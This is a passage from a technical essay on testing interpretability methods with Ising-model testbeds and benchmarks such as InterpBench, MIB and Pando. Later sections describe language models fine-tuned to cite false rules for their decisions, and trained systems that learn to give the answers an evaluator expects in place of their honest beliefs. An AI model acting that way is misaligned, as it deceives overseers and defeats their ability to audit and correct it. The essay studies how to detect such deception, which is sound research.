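A correlation between a feature and a known quantity is evidence that the feature represents that quantity only if the data distinguish the quantity from other candidates and editing the feature has the effect expected from changing the quantity. For magnetisation $M$ and energy $E$, one could test both conditions by generating large lattices with many different couplings $K$ and fields $B$, and training a network to predict masked spins without giving it $K$ or $B$. The log-odds that a masked spin points up are $2K$ times the sum of its neighbours, plus $2B$, so the network would have to infer $K$ and $B$ from the other spins. $E$ and $M$ contain all the information relevant to that inference.

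An edit that makes the network infer a stronger field should raise the log-odds by the same amount for every masked spin. An edit that makes it infer a stronger coupling should push each prediction towards the majority of the neighbours. Starting from $K = 0.4407$ and no field, the exact probabilities of pointing up are:

| Four neighbours | Before the edit | Field raised to 0.1 | Coupling raised by 0.05 |
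|---|---|---|---|
| All up | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.981 |
| Two up, two down | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.5 |
| All down | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

If the experimenter looked only at spins with four upward neighbours, both edits would seem to make "up" more likely, so the other two rows are needed to distinguish them.

The consensus direction needs a different test, which is to change the consensus from up to down in a network trained at a fixed $K = 0.5$ with no field. This should lower the prediction for a spin far from all visible ones from 0.956 to 0.044. It should not affect a masked spin whose four neighbours are visible, because those neighbours already determine its exact probability.

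## Which conclusions carry over to large models

Researchers test interpretability methods on small networks to learn which methods to trust on large ones. Failures in these tests carry over better than successes. If a method cannot find a variable that a small, near-optimal network uses, it has a defect that researchers should explain before relying on it elsewhere. Finding the variable is weaker evidence about the method, because any good method should find it and many bad ones may too.

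Failing the Ising test can be much stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidate methods work on large models, and that the Ising test is passed by 95% of the methods that work there and 60% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, a pass then raises the probability that a method works on large models from 0.5 to 0.61, while a failure lowers it to 0.11.

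This result depends heavily on 95% of good methods passing the test. Fewer will pass if the small network lacks something they need. If only 65% pass, the probability that a method is good is 0.52 after a pass and 0.47 after a failure, so the test would be almost worthless. Sparse autoencoders may have this problem because they look for many rarely active features that share dimensions. The 4×4 lattice has only four hidden spins, and a network with 64 dimensions has room to represent each one separately.

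Failing to find a variable counts against an interpretability method only if the network needs that variable. A network trained on the three-leaf star doesn't need the hidden spin.

### Networks with planted circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) rely on the same asymmetry in *INTERPBENCH*. They describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that cannot recover the right circuits (the sets of components and connections that carry out a task) in the benchmark will not give faithful results in the most capable language models. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers with known circuits, so it provides ground truth about the network's own algorithm, which an Ising model does not.

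Gupta and colleagues built 85 of these networks from programs that a tool called Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained new transformers to follow the same circuits. During training, they copied a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, made the matching change in the compiled network, and penalised any difference between the two networks' outputs. With this penalty alone, components outside the circuit could still affect the output, so they added a second penalty for when copying an activation into one of those components changed the output.

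They then used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. It did better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork-probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from a gradient, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points did not differ significantly from ACDC.

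The test itself may partly explain the poor scores. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every edit gave the correct output. Saturation can cause this. The slope of a predicted probability $p$ with respect to its log-odds is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$ but 0.219 at the star's prediction of 0.676. If saturation is the cause, a network trained on spins would be less affected, because many of its correct predictions are far from 0 and 1.

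Gupta and colleagues also left sparse autoencoders out of the comparison because their networks have too few features to give a meaningful result. The "worst case" therefore applies only to methods that can be properly tested on a small network.

Even a planted circuit may not be known exactly. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, other components did too. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider replacement by zeros unreliable.

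### When the list of variables is unknown

An experimenter with the 4×4 lattice knows there are four hidden spins to look for, but nobody has a list of the variables to look for in a language model. A probe for one variable may therefore be detecting a correlated variable that nobody thought to check, and an edit may change both.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that illustrates how much a list helps. It covers four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. In one part, a method has to find where a language model stores a named variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Editing the model there should change its answer exactly as changing the variable would in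 a proposed causal model of the task.

The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn the part of the activations where such edits work. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. But distributed alignment search requires the experimenter to name the variable and say what changing it should do, so it can't help with a variable that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders might still find some of those, because the test covered only variables on the list.

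The other part of the benchmark scores circuits in models where nobody knows the true one. Let $m$ measure how strongly a model prefers one answer to another. If $N$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ the model with every component disabled, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

If the full model scores 4 and the disabled one scores 0, a circuit that scores 3 has a faithfulness $f$ of 0.75, and one that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.25. Mueller and colleagues summarize faithfulness across circuits of different sizes in two ways. The first is the area under $f$, which is higher for a value of 1.25 than for 0.75. The second is the area between $f$ and 1, where both values count as equally wrong because each is 0.25 away from 1.

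Both summaries measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but a circuit the model doesn't normally use could also reproduce it. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a network like those of Gupta and colleagues, where they could count correctly and incorrectly identified connections.

Withholding the list of hidden variables would make the Ising test harder and more realistic. One researcher could build a larger lattice with an undisclosed number of small hidden clusters, and another could search the trained network for them. The exact posteriors would still be available for scoring. However, the second researcher would know that the missing variables are spins, whereas in a language model even the type of variable is unknown.

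### Directed causes and steering

Text often describes processes in which causes have a direction. A wet street is evidence of rain, but not if you hosed it down yourself. An Ising magnet can't test whether a network distinguishes observing from intervening, because observing a spin and clamping it have the same effect on the distribution of the other spins. Defenders of Ising tests can respond by using a small directed process with labeled interventions, for which exact answers are still easy to compute.

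However, directed data would not settle what a steering vector represents. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that successful steering identifies a "control handle" but does not show that the model represents the concept. They separate three questions, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before: whether A and B occur together, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different.

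A steering experiment shows that adding a vector $v$ to a model's activations changes its output. The claim that the model represents honesty, for example, is stronger, because it means that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable the model uses to compute its answers. But $v$ might mix several concepts, be one of many vectors that work equally well, or act through a route the model does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want to see that the vector works on different data, that its effect stays within a specific part of the activations, and that the edit combines correctly with the model's other computations.

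Part of this argument can be measured in the star, because the exact predictions after the next spin arrives differ between an edit that changed the belief about $h$ and one that changed only the output. No calculation gives such predictions for honesty in a language model. The experimental design does carry over. The researcher states what further consequences the edit should have before making it, and does not use those consequences to choose the edit's strength.

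Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and its result depends on how strongly one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

A pragmatic objection is that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not the methods find the true internal variable. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. The pragmatic position is reasonable for someone who needs control only in situations like those already tested, but it is much less reassuring for someone worried about how a model will behave in new ones.

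### Networks that use shortcuts

A small network can come close to the exact posterior if it is trained on enough spins. Language models may instead rely on shortcuts that work on most of their training text. A probe fitted to the exact posterior could then output that posterior even though the model's own estimate is cruder.

An approximate rule can give nearly the same answer as exact inference. In the 4×4 lattice, adding the evidence from both hidden neighbours of $h_1$ gives log-odds of 1.735, while the exact value is 1.587. The defender can use this difference by stopping a network's training early. If the network's predictions still match the additive rule, a probe should return 1.735, and one that returns 1.587 has done part of the calculation itself.

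Undertraining produces fairly orderly shortcuts, whereas shortcuts in text can come from accidental correlations. An experimenter can also plant such a correlation in the Ising data. Suppose each training sample from the star includes a marker that agrees with $h$ 95% of the time. If two visible spins point up and the marker points down, the log-odds that $h$ points up are $2 - \ln 19 = -0.944$, a probability of 0.28. If the marker is then made random at test time, the correct probability becomes 0.881, but a network that still relies on the marker will behave as if it were 0.28 and predict that $s_3$ points up with probability 0.398. A good probe should return 0.28 here, because it is meant to measure the probability the network uses, even when that probability is wrong.

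### Data that change over time

Every sample from a standard Ising testbed has the same couplings, so a probe has to work under only one set of conditions. In text, topics and speakers change, and the information relevant to the next word accumulates. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the number of dimensions over which two language models' activations varied grew steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change. The activations of up to 500 preceding tokens accounted for as much as 80% of the variance at a given position.

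These findings conflict with the assumptions of sparse autoencoders. Lubana and colleagues show that the usual training objective treats features at different positions as independent and the expected number of active features as the same at every position. If the activations vary in more dimensions than this number allows, two similar activations can get different sets of features. A sparse autoencoder that worked well on lattices all generated the same way might therefore do worse on a long document.

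Mixed temperatures would make the spin data more like text. For example, each sample could be a visible chain with a coupling of 0.2 or 0.8, chosen with equal probability. If eight of the first ten neighbouring pairs agree, the posterior probability that the coupling is 0.8 is 0.71, and the next spin agrees with the one before it with probability 0.76. The network has to update this estimate over the whole sequence. The coupling could also change partway through a sample, and variable elimination would still give exact answers as long as the experimenter specified how often it changes.

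### Inferred distributions in Llama-3.2

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model infers a similar background variable. They gave Llama-3.2 lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Linear probes distinguished nine means, from 300 to 700, with accuracy 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But the activations for the nine means lay along a curve, and a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked poorly on pairs further along the curve.

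They then compared two ways of steering the model from a mean of 300, with a standard deviation of 100, to a mean of 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700 produced an average prediction of 500, but the predictions were much too spread out. Moving them along the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100. A third method, based on a family of probes for different means, also preserved the spread, at least for means between 300 and 500.

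Sarfati and colleagues conclude that purely linear representations of concepts are often inadequate. But a linear representation of beliefs would also produce a curve here, so their result may not conflict with the finding that the activations of small transformers trained on hidden Markov models represented beliefs linearly. The midpoint between certainty that the mean is 300 and certainty that it is 700 is a 50% belief in each. The correct prediction for that belief is a mixture with two peaks, a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} = 224$. A single normal distribution centred on 500 is not a mixture of the other two, so it must lie off the straight line between them.

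The broad output could therefore be the right response to an edit that expresses uncertainty between two means. If the straight line averaged log-probabilities instead, the halfway output would be a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Checking whether the steered output has peaks near 300 and 700 would help decide between these explanations.

As with some of the small transformers, the probes may be decoding the next prediction, which the mean and standard deviation determine. The researchers also steered the last layer, where little computation remains.

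Another part of the study shows why an exact posterior is harder to define outside a testbed. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched the mean to 700. The model's average prediction adjusted quickly, but the spread of its predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. After 300 new numbers, an ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changes would predict a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. The model differs greatly from that observer, but an ideal observer who expected occasional switches would also adapt quickly. Researchers can't measure how far the model's belief is from the correct posterior without knowing which assumption it makes.

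### Many features in the same dimensions

Language models probably represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.125 for 64 dimensions and 0.022 for 2,048. An edit along one direction also changes a probe's reading along another, by that fraction of the edit's size. With hundreds of active features, these small changes can add up. A probe or edit that works when four hidden spins have separate directions hasn't been tested with this kind of overlap.

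Larger lattices help only if the network runs out of dimensions. It would be more direct to train a network on 500 separate stars, with five in each sample. Each symbol would name a star and give the value of one of its visible spins, and the next symbol could belong to any of the five. The network would need to represent probabilities for all five hidden spins at once and reuse its 64 dimensions across samples. Because the stars are independent, the exact answers would be as easy to compute as before. This would also be a fairer test of sparse autoencoders than the 4×4 lattice. Gupta and colleagues propose a similar extension of their benchmark, in which each network would implement many circuits.

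Stars that do not influence one another are still simpler than related concepts. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict Llama-3.2's activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate shifts for each. The predictions did not match the actual activations, even with only two variables.

### Planted rules and misleading explanations

Training also influences what a language model says about its own decisions. If the stated reasons differ from the real ones, a probe might detect the reasons the model is about to give. This problem doesn't arise in a network that only predicts spins, because nobody trains it to answer questions about $h$.

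*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using 720 copies of the language model Gemma-2-2B, each fine-tuned to follow a known rule. Each model received ten pieces of information about a case, such as a car for sale, and answered yes or no. Its rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten pieces. The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently cite an unrelated rule.

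They then tested whether interpretability tools help someone to predict a model's decisions. A stronger language model saw ten inputs with the decisions, sometimes together with the output of one tool, and guessed the rule. Another model applied the guess to the remaining inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were right:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
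|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, a gradient-based method that estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a decision, improved the predictions in all three settings. The logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into word predictions, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did the sparse autoencoder or circuit tracing. When the model's explanations of its own decisions were truthful, prompting it for them worked best.

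Whether a piece of information was part of the rule explained 56% of the variance in relevance patching scores, but only 2% of the variance in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended more on which piece of information was being scored, which explained 47% of their variance, so they reflected the input more than the decision.

The advantage of looking inside the model was still modest. Zhong and colleagues also tested a program that used only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree. The program took a vote among trees that fitted the examples. It scored 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost as much as relevance patching, and 77.1% on models with no explanation.

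Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures are informative because auditing a real model should be harder than this. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a reason to be careful with that argument. They measured how much fine-tuning had damaged 80 of the 720 models. These models kept about 86% of the original Gemma's score on a conversation test, but scored only 47% on a test of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's.

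Wang and colleagues then trained new models on the same rules with a different method, in which the models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. The new models were closer to the original. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with three planted quirks, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge.

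The logit lens's failure may thus come partly from the damage to the test models. But a correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the baseline on undamaged models, and the 19 models share only three quirks, so they are not 19 independent tests. The sparse autoencoders were also at a disadvantage, because they came from the original Gemma and might have had no features for the new rules. Before blaming a method for a failure on spins, an experimenter could train several networks on the same lattice in different ways. The exact answers would be the same for all of them, so a failure that occurred with only one type of training would suggest a problem with the network rather than the method.

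### Answers that nobody can check

Answers are hardest to validate when humans do not know the correct one. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers can train a system to report its beliefs honestly about variables the developers cannot observe. The paper defines an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable.

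Some of Friedl and colleagues' assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The system and its developers share one list of variables, questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the training method is not biased toward any of the systems that perform optimally on the training data.

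Two results have been proved about systems trained on an evaluator's judgements. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will learn to give the answers the evaluator expects, because those earn the most reward. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator's judgement, because that system and an honest one give the same answers on the training data and so earn the same reward.

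For example, suppose developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using code that an engineer can check reliably. For that code, "Is this correct?" and "Would the engineer approve this?" have the same answer. The answers differ when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

According to the theorem, training may produce the wrong system, but the theorem does not establish how likely this is. Its assumptions also exclude training methods that favour honest systems for some other reason. It does not apply directly to probes, because it concerns training based only on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave the use of interpretability methods as feedback to future work.

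But a probe faces a similar ambiguity. If researchers fit and validate it on code that engineers can check, it may detect either the model's belief about the code or the model's prediction of the engineer's verdict. Researchers can't tell which from high accuracy on known answers, and they have no labels for the cases that matter most. Editing the activations might help if the two variables have different effects on something researchers can observe.

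An Ising testbed can reproduce this situation while holding back the correct answers for later checking. Suppose a network receives all three visible spins of the star and must guess which way $h$ points, but the evaluator sees only $s_1$ and rewards answers that match it. If the three spins agree in every training example, the evaluator always rewards the best possible guess. The rules "follow the majority" and "copy $s_1$" then earn the same reward, and a probe fitted to these examples cannot distinguish them either.

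In ordinary samples from the star at $K = 0.5$, the other two spins both disagree with $s_1$ about 20% of the time. The experimenter can reserve those cases for the final test. If $s_1$ points down and the other two point up, the exact probability that $h$ points up is 0.731. A network that has learned to copy the evaluator will answer "down". If its predictions of further spins show that it tracks $h$ correctly, a probe for its belief about $h$ should still return 0.731.
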